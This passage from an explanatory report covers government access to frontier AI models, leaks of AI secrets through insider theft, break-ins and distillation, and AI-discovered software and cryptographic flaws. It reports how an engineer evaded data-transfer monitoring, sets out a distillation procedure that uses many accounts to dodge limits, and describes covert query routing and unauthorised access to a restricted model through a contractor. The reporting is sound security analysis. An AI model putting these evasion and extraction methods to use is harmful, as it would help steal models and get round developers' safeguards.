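Three days later Trump signed a directive on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should obtain and use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed them to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing rules so they could adopt new models from several companies quickly. The stated aim was to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff, which implied that, three years after GPT-4, the staff often had worse AI than the public.

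Other parts deal with the causes of the delay. Officials had 90 days to plan secure computing centres large enough for advanced models, and 120 days to produce standard testing methods. The NSA and other agencies were also to help willing companies protect their models, for example by vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats and countering distillation. This help could make the companies' secrets safer, and would give the agencies a closer view of how the companies work.

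The directive also responds to the quarrel with Anthropic, without naming the company. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that national security staff depend on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies, as far as the law allows. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

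In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the government needs such terms because the United States is a very large customer for a technology it did not design, cannot copy and cannot easily give up. A contract can stop a supplier from switching off a model, but it does not give the government the ability to build the next one.

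### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same model with extra safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026), Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

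Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. The shutdown affected NSA analysts too. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some of them were told they would lose Mythos, though the agency could perhaps keep using earlier versions under older arrangements. The agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, lost access because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing.

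Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. TechSpot treated this as a likely reason for the government's order. An American official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Such a test would show that the model was useful to the NSA, but not that outsiders could use it to break in from the internet.

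The government had lifted the restrictions by late August. In the meantime, some of the country's most skilled hackers had lost access to a tool because of an order meant to keep it from foreigners. The directive of 5 June would not have prevented this, because it protects agencies against interference by companies and adversaries, not by their own government.

If the NSA had held a copy of the model on an isolated network, Anthropic could not have switched it off remotely. An agency that fears losing access to a model therefore has good reason to want its own copy, even if it is several months old.

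### The scheme in practice

The White House said it had completed the framework for early access by the order's deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials showed the framework to a larger group of companies. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it, and it was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

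Most of what is known comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), officials asked for models as close to launch as possible and planned to have people from several parts of the administration review them. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define either condition, so smaller developers cannot reliably tell whether they are covered.

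The framework leaves out open-weight models, and Axios reported that the framework also disclaims any intention to restrict them after release. This hardly matters for the access claim, because an agency can download such a model like anyone else. It matters more for security, because the point of early testing is to fix weaknesses before attackers have the model, and a developer cannot recall published weights.

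Officials had several reasons to hesitate over open models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was urging the world to adopt American ones. An extra review might have slowed their adoption. Many of the strongest open models came from China, whose companies were unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA. One lobbyist told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials said, however, that they were considering adding open-weight models later (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

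The list of trusted partners caused more confusion. Being on it could give a bank or software company weeks to fix its systems before rivals and attackers had the same model. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. But when the framework was ready in August, Axios could not establish who the partners would be (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

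On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He said that the agency was talking to many of the frontier companies, but did not name them or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One pointed out that he could have meant any of several forms of access. His remark is good evidence that the NSA wants access, but weaker evidence of what access it has, and it does not show that the agency was seeking the models' weights.

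### Allied agencies

American companies build most of the closed frontier models, so allied agencies need the cooperation of both the companies and Washington. By 19 April, the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They got access about as quickly as the NSA and sooner than CISA.

Project Glasswing later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The June export order targeted foreign users, and Anthropic had to cut them off at very short notice, which showed how fragile this kind of access was. It is also uncertain whether foreign governments can become trusted partners under the American scheme. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

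NATO has bought systems that it can run itself. In 2025 it acquired a version of Palantir's Maven, which uses AI to help commanders interpret intelligence and other battlefield information. Later that year it signed a contract with Google for cloud computing and AI on machines cut off from the internet. These purchases give NATO somewhere to keep its own copy of a model, which would be harder for Washington to withdraw than access to a service. They do not show how soon NATO gets the newest models.

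### Surveillance and secrecy

The agencies want AI partly because they collect far more than their staff can read, and because they expect rivals to use it regardless. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could sharply change the threat from hackers within months. Kosiba said people at the NSA would always check that its use of the models complied with the law.

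Privacy groups doubt that the law is enough. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the June directive gives only "lip service" to civil liberties. The directive forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", a narrower ban than the one Anthropic wanted on mass domestic surveillance. This matters because a shortage of readers has always limited what agencies could do with the information they lawfully held. A model could read a month of SHAMROCK's telegrams very quickly, so AI can make surveillance much more intrusive without any change in the law. Kosiba's human checkers may catch unlawful uses, but this more intrusive surveillance would be lawful.

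Outsiders also have less information about AI models than they did. CAISI, which has since changed its name, used to publish some of its findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop. By November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics feared that politics or the industry's wishes would influence its findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

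It is reasonable to classify some of this testing, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help people who want to do the same. But officials could publish the framework's definitions, or the number of models they have tested, without helping hackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes the June order, arguing that the public should have verifiable evidence about AI rather than having to trust institutions.

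The administration's next step, the September accord, was also voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts the accord's reliance on companies' own controls and outside auditors with the government scrutiny envisaged in the June order. Auditors hired by a company may make its models safer, but they will not tell the public how the NSA uses those models.

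### The lag for each model

The lags below run from each model's announcement, because companies rarely reveal when they first had it working. The lags became much shorter between 2023 and 2026, but part of that change reflects a difference in what the agencies received. GPT-4 and the early Claude models had to run on classified networks, whereas Mythos came through a restricted programme that did not necessarily involve installing a copy. The lag for GPT-4 is understated because it ends with Microsoft's offer, which came before anyone could use the model on a top-secret network. For Mythos, the end date is a press report that the NSA was already using the model, so the true lag was shorter. None of the reports establishes that an agency had unrestricted possession of a closed model's weights.

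| Model | Announced | First reported agency access | Form of access | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Offered to American agencies, May 2024 | Copy for top-secret networks, awaiting accreditation | Nearly 14 months to the offer |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Offered to American agencies, November 2024 | Hosted on partners' secure systems | About 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | Offered to American agencies, November 2024 | Hosted on partners' secure systems | Under 5 months |
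| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | NSA, by 19 April 2026 | Restricted programme | 12 days at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | British agencies, by 19 April 2026 | Through the AI Security Institute | 12 days at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | CISA, still without it later in April | None | More than 12 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | NSA, by late June 2026, when parts of it lost access | Restricted programme, at least for red teams | Under 3 weeks |
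| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Federal customers in general, August 2026 | Company's service, approved for government use | About a month |

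## How fast AI leaks from the companies that build it, 2022–2026

American intelligence agencies bought recent models or got them by asking. Rival states' agencies usually can't get them this way, but the access claim is not limited to any one country's agencies. Employees have taken files, hackers have broken in, outsiders have used a restricted model, and Chinese developers have allegedly trained their own models on an American model's answers. The evidence for these losses ranges from a criminal conviction to a suspicion that one unnamed person described to a reporter.

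The easiest way for a foreign agency to get access to a company's AI is to become a customer under a false identity. According to The Korea Times' *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026), Anthropic shut down state-sponsored surveillance operations from China, Iran and west Africa between January and July 2026. In one case, a contractor for Mali's security authorities had used Claude to design intelligence-gathering software. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to write about 16 pieces of software for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. At one point the default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic found signs linking the account to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, but did not claim that the army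 itself was the user.

If Anthropic identified these users correctly, foreign security services already have the weakest kind of access, as users of the company's models. Anthropic could read their requests and close their accounts, so a serious rival would rather have the weights or the training methods.

### Theft by a Google engineer

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps AI chips run efficiently. The original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), dates his first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last of the main series to 2 May 2023. To evade Google's monitoring of transfers out of its network, Ding copied material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account.

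Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when he uploaded more files to another account. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted his copies, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. Google found those on about 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. More than 19 months had passed since the first upload. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

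Ding took more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips that Google designs for AI, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the material. Someone with these pages would know a good deal about how to build a supercomputer that trains frontier models, but would still have to buy or make the chips.

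In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would help the Chinese state, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

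The case therefore proves that an employee took valuable AI secrets for his own Chinese ventures, but not that a Chinese agency received them or that anyone built a computer from them. Ding told investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology, but startup founders often promise more than they can deliver.

Ding's sentence also bears on Oliver Habryka's argument that governments can punish leakers more severely than companies can. The judge gave him one day less than 12 months, which according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* was still above the standard range of zero to six months. Peter Williams, who sold a defence contractor's exploits to a Russian broker, got 87 months. Joshua Schulte got 40 years for leaking the CIA's tools and for other crimes.

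### Break-ins

In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest work, and stole details of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been taken and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, later warned its board that the company was doing too little to keep out Chinese spies. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

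The public learned of the OpenAI breach about 15 months after the company's staff did, and only because insiders told a newspaper about it. Other companies may have had similar breaches and not disclosed them.

Outside organisations that work with the developers are targets too. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, disclosed two security incidents from 2026. According to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026), attackers stole a digital key in March and used about $600,000 worth of access to public models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own use of the models is normally heavy. In May, other attackers probed its systems for a way into frontier models, but METR found no evidence that they had reached anything private.

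### Unauthorised use of Mythos

The NSA had access to Claude Mythos Preview within 12 days of its announcement on 7 April 2026. A group on the chat service Discord reportedly had access on the first day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relates Bloomberg's account of how the group did it. One member's work as a contractor for Anthropic gave the group part of the access it needed. The members then guessed where the model was, using what hackers had learned about Anthropic's habits from Mercor, a start-up involved in AI training.

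The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web, and was still using the model when the story appeared on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The demonstration makes the story credible, although the group's account of its methods is harder to check. Members of a chat group could apparently use Mythos for part of April, while CISA could not.

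The group could use Mythos but never had its weights, and it reportedly launched no cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive, said a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That reasoning is sound, but his conclusion that China must already have got in is a guess.

The evidence of Chinese access to Mythos is thin. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from the model. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used it. Fortune (2026) notes that nobody has explained the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their discussions.

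### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

By December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but lesser models had leaked. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024, the head of Mistral, a French AI company, said that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in.

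The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A foreign agency with a stolen model would want to keep the theft secret, and the CIA took nearly eleven months to learn that it had lost its hacking tools. Still, a frontier model's weights are a very large file, and copying them takes time and leaves traces that a careful company can look for.

### How distillation works

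In distillation, a rival trains a "student" model on the answers of a better "teacher":

1. The rival gathers questions in the area it cares about, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher, often through many accounts to avoid limits on use, and saves the answers.
3. It throws out the bad answers. For programming this is easy, because a computer can run the code and check the result.
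4. It trains the student to produce the good ones. The student reads a question, gives a probability to every possible next word, and adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual word more likely.
5. It tests the student, finds where it is still weak, and sends the teacher more questions of that kind.

The penalty that training reduces in step 4 is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p,$$

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's word. (Models really work with fragments of words, which makes no difference here.) If the student gave that word a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, it is about 0.2. Repeated over millions of answers, these small corrections change what the student can do.

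Distillation can be very effective for a narrow skill. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with the help of its own reasoning model, R1. Some of these models outperformed o1-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on mathematics tests.

Training on a stronger model's answers does not copy all of its abilities, however. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found these models about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had mostly picked up its confident style. The models improved little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well.

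The ability to do long tasks is harder to copy than the ability to do short ones because small errors accumulate. If a student model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time (0.99^10) but a 200-step task only about 13% of the time. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the decline is less steep in practice, but a student can match its teacher on exam questions and still be much worse at a week's work.

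### The accusations against Chinese developers

American complaints about distillation became much more specific in 2026. In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said only that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, according to *У Claude могли украсть кибернавыки* (Antipov, 2026), it accused the technology company Alibaba of making 28.8 million requests.

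By September the figure for Alibaba had grown to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic was now accusing seven laboratories in China, including Xiaomi's, and said Alibaba's traffic had peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The total is about 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models, so a shortage of answers probably did not limit what Alibaba could copy.

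Moonshot allegedly used a subtler method. Anthropic says that when people put questions to Moonshot's own service, the company secretly passed some of them to Claude and kept the answers as training data. The Korea Times gives the scale of one episode as almost 300,000 requests over ten days, through 5,380 accounts. The averages show why this would be harder to spot:

| Alleged operator | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
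|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Fewer than 6 |

An account that sends 850 requests a day looks automated, but at six a day it looks like an ordinary customer's. The questions would also have read like an ordinary customer's, because they came from real customers. Some contained sensitive personal information, and Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its users where their questions were going.

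All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its records. The Straits Times' report included no reply from any of the accused companies. DeepSeek had addressed the older charge in September 2025, in material published with a paper in *Nature*. It acknowledged that the web pages it trained on included answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added such answers in the final stage of its basic training. That denial covers only one model and does not address the 2026 claims.

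Even if the accusations are true, they do not show how much the copying helped. Alibaba and Moonshot employ skilled researchers and have trained capable models of their own. Anthropic can count the exchanges, but only the accused companies know how much the copying improved their models.

### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 RAND report, sorts attackers into five levels by the people, time and money behind an operation.

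| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

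Five security levels correspond to these attackers. A company at security level 3 can probably stop a level 3 attacker but not a level 4 one. RAND's advice includes keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access to them.

None of the publicly known losses required an attacker at the top of this scale. Ding was an insider acting largely alone, and the Discord group used a contractor's access and a good guess. These cases show that a determined state could start with the same weaknesses, but little else about how the companies would fare against one.

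Companies have admitted that they are not ready for such an opponent. *Situational Awareness* points out that in 2024 Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on its own 0-to-4 security scale. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security for a new model and said that it aimed to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but it expressly excluded state programmes that target the company in particular. Anthropic was therefore claiming roughly level 3 in RAND's terms.

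### Why methods are harder to guard

Unlike model weights, training methods aren't confined to known places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways an attacker could obtain them and asked 20 specialists which were feasible. The specialists rated approaches through people highly for every level of attacker. Even an amateur can hear something useful from an employee who talks too freely at a conference, and better firewalls won't prevent that. The panel was small and its ratings are judgements, but the 2023 breach of OpenAI fits them well. The hacker didn't reach the models but got details of the technology from employees' written discussions.

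A company that wants to protect its methods must first protect its weights, since these can reveal some of those methods. After that, the study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know a whole method. The lower levels of protection are ordinary good practice. The highest two involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and may be impossible without the state's help. These two levels would also slow research more than the equivalent measures for weights do, because researchers who can work without handling the weights still have to discuss ideas.

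Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate what any particular theft would save a rival, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Better methods make computing power about three times as productive each year, and developers also use about five times as much of it. Together these multiply effective computing power by 15. A rival that stole a full year's worth of methods would gain the factor of three at once, and at the frontier's pace that is worth

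$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 15} \approx 0.41 \text{ years},$$

or about five months. The rival would still have to find the chips itself.

Five months is a small gain from such a complete theft, though averages may understate it. If a single idea leads to a new kind of model, as happened with OpenAI's reasoning models in 2024, a rival without it could fall much further behind. A thief without the chips or engineers to use a method could still sell it.

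DeepSeek's success shows how much good methods can achieve, and how easily people exaggerate their effect. Its models of late 2024 and early 2025 rivalled the leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power. The company reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of one of them, and many people mistook that figure for the whole cost. It left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

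### How far open-weight models are behind

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best public measure of how long a frontier ability stays exclusive. Researchers take an open model's score on a set of tests, find when a closed model first reached that score, and count the months between the two models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks.

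The lag varies with the task. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot acknowledges that its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but says it beat some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Developers also know which tests matter and can train for them, so a model that is four months behind on tests may be further behind in ordinary use.

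The count also starts too late, at a closed model's release. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Open-weight developers delay their releases too, so the two delays partly cancel out. If the closed company waits longer than the open-weight developer, the true lag is longer than the published one.

This lag sets an upper limit on how long the ability stayed exclusive, but it doesn't show when, or whether, the secret behind it leaked. The secret may have leaked on the first day, or never, as with GCHQ's version of RSA, which outsiders discovered independently. An open-weight developer may catch up by using published research, hiring a rival's staff, distilling a rival's model, stealing its methods or having the same idea, and it usually combines several of these. Moonshot, which makes one of the strongest open-weight models, is among the companies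 that Anthropic accuses of distillation.

### Why months instead of years

Government secrets lasted much longer than this. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the NSA kept EternalBlue from the public for more than five years. AI companies may guard their technology less well than governments did, or AI may be easier to reproduce.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies guard their secrets less well than governments do. Google took 19 months to find Ding's uploads, and unauthorized users apparently had access to Anthropic's Mythos for two weeks. But governments have often done no better, as the losses of the atomic bomb design and the CIA's hacking tools showed. Poor security also doesn't easily explain why American AI companies, which try to keep secrets from one another, keep overtaking each other within months. Employees who change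 jobs take some methods with them, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Reasoning models are a better test of how fast AI leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning, partly so that competitors could not train on it. About four months later DeepSeek released R1 and published its method, which relied mainly on rewarding the model for correct answers. Wiener's point about the atomic bomb seems to apply here, because o1 showed that the approach worked. Copying another model's outputs may also have helped DeepSeek, but the published method doesn't require it, and other developers soon reproduced parts of that method.

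Comparing lags from the moment outsiders could first see that something worked makes the contrast with older secrets clearer.

| Technology | What outsiders saw | What they then did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Soviet Union tested a copy | About 49 months |
| Public-key cryptography | Diffie and Hellman's paper, November 1976 | MIT researchers devised RSA | Less than a year |
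| Reasoning models | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek released R1 | About 4 months |
| EternalBlue | The published tool, April 2017 | Attackers launched WannaCry | 28 days |

The Soviet Union took the longest, despite its stolen designs, because it needed uranium and reactors. The mathematicians needed almost no equipment, and the hackers had a finished program. AI lies between these cases. A developer needs many chips, but a large company may own them before it learns what to do with them. Ease of reproduction therefore explains more of the difference than weak security does, at least for rivals as well equipped as China's leading developers.

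The comparison also suggests that selling a technology shortens the seller's lead. AI companies release their best models to customers, so from the first day rivals can see what is possible, test the models and collect their answers. By contrast, the NSA used EternalBlue in secret, and Britain kept the magnetron away from enemy territory for three years. A government that never let outsiders see its model could expect a lead of more than four months, but nobody can estimate how much more by studying models that were on sale.

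## AI that finds what agencies have kept secret, 2026

AI companies' models also threaten secrets unrelated to AI. Intelligence agencies used to be among the few organisations with the resources to search for software flaws and weak ciphers on a large scale. In 2026 companies' models began to find both. This gives agencies a new source of discoveries but makes the ones they already have harder to keep secret.

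### Software flaws

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. An agency that had known about that flaw would have had good reason to expect it to stay secret, since nobody had reported it in 27 years.

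Outsiders could confirm only part of this. Anthropic said that software makers had so far fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so it could not describe the rest without helping attackers. Reviewers it hired checked 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Software makers provide better evidence, because they have no reason to fix flaws that don't exist. Mozilla said that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found.

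Anthropic reported flaws privately to the software's makers and, through Project Glasswing, let selected organisations search their own software. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that an AI scan in October found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main program behind Bitcoin, and that the developers also kept it private until they had released repairs. Once people install such a repair, any agency that had been keeping the flaw secret can no longer use it against them.

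There seems to be no published measurement of how often outsiders found agencies' flaws in 2026, and the older estimates date from before AI models joined the search. An illustration shows how much depends on the rate. If outsiders find a share *r* of a stock of secret flaws each year, they will have found half of it after

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1 - r)} \text{ years}.$$

That takes about 12 years at 5.7%, the lowest of the older estimates, and about two years at 30%, a rate assumed only for this example.

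An agency can also use AI to find new flaws. If it finds *a* flaws a year and loses a share *r* of its stock each year, the stock settles at about *a*/*r*. With 20 new flaws a year, the stock settles at about 350 at the lower loss rate and 67 at the higher one. At the higher rate, the agency would need to find 105 a year to get back to 350. A good model might make this possible. But a software maker with the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, so the agency would need a better model, more computing power or targets that few others examine.

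### The first attacks on ciphers

In July Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped it improve attacks on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Neither result required changes to products already in use.

Claude took about a week to work out the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct, Coin Insider reported. People can test an exploit by running it, but they have to check a mathematical argument step by step. An agency with many mathematicians may therefore benefit more from such a model than a company with few, at least until machines can do more of the checking.

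### What a lattice problem is

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that unreleased Claude models had found. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break RSA and most other public-key systems, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology has issued "post-quantum" replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on lattice problems.

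A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on endless graph paper, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. In one common problem, somebody picks a grid point, moves a short distance away and announces the new position, and everyone else has to find the original point. This is easy on graph paper, but nobody has published a fast way to do it in hundreds of dimensions.

The ciphers use a version that looks like school algebra with small mistakes added. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and that totals wrap around at 17, as hours do at 12. The owner of the key works out two sums:

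$$4 \times 3 + 7 \times 5 = 47 \rightarrow 13, \qquad 9 \times 3 + 2 \times 5 = 37 \rightarrow 3.$$

She publishes the multipliers but gives the answers as 14 and 2, each wrong by one. An attacker who solves these equations in the usual way gets 5 and 4, which is far from correct. With two unknowns and a few more equations, he could try all 289 possible pairs, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns.

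So many unknowns need many multipliers, which would make the keys large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA save space by arranging the multipliers in square blocks. Each row in a block is the row above shifted by one place, with the number pushed off the end moved to the front and its sign changed. Mathematicians call a lattice with this pattern structured. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a cryptographer at the security company Trail of Bits explains that the best practical attacks ignore the pattern. It had been an open question whether an attacker could exploit it.

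### What Anthropic's main paper shows

Anthropic's main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to exploit the pattern. If *n* is the size of a block and the number of blocks stays the same, the work grows roughly as

$$n^{C \log n},$$

where *C* is a constant. The work that earlier methods need grows exponentially, which is much faster once *n* is large enough. For small blocks the constant matters more. The table illustrates this with simple formulas, 2^(*n*/2) steps for an older method and 2^(20 (log₂ *n*)²) for the new one. The 2 and the 20 are made up.

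| Block size | Older method, steps | New method, steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2880 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3920 |

In this example the new method is better only at the largest size, where neither method is close to practical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of 256, so the discovery does not endanger keys in use.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, reached the same verdict in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It calculated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions of the two standards. One member, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, told Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, that the attack would take "a computer much larger than the observable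 universe".

The standards' more secure versions also add blocks while keeping the block size at 256, which happens to help against the new attack because the computation it requires grows very steeply with the number of blocks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the danger to this kind of encryption may depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce that computation. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will make real keys easier to break.

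The verdict deserves a good deal of trust because the group's members act independently of their employers, and some of them helped build the mathematical foundations of the standards. They used AI models to help estimate the computing resources the attack would need, but the margin is so large that a moderate error would not change the verdict. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic also wrote out its main claims in Lean, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

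CIRG recommended that organisations keep adopting the post-quantum standards, because large quantum computers could break the older systems with far less effort. It also advised using the highest security level they can and combining ciphers based on different mathematics. The other three papers were somewhat reassuring because they strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give an attacker less to exploit.

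### Two weeks of secrecy

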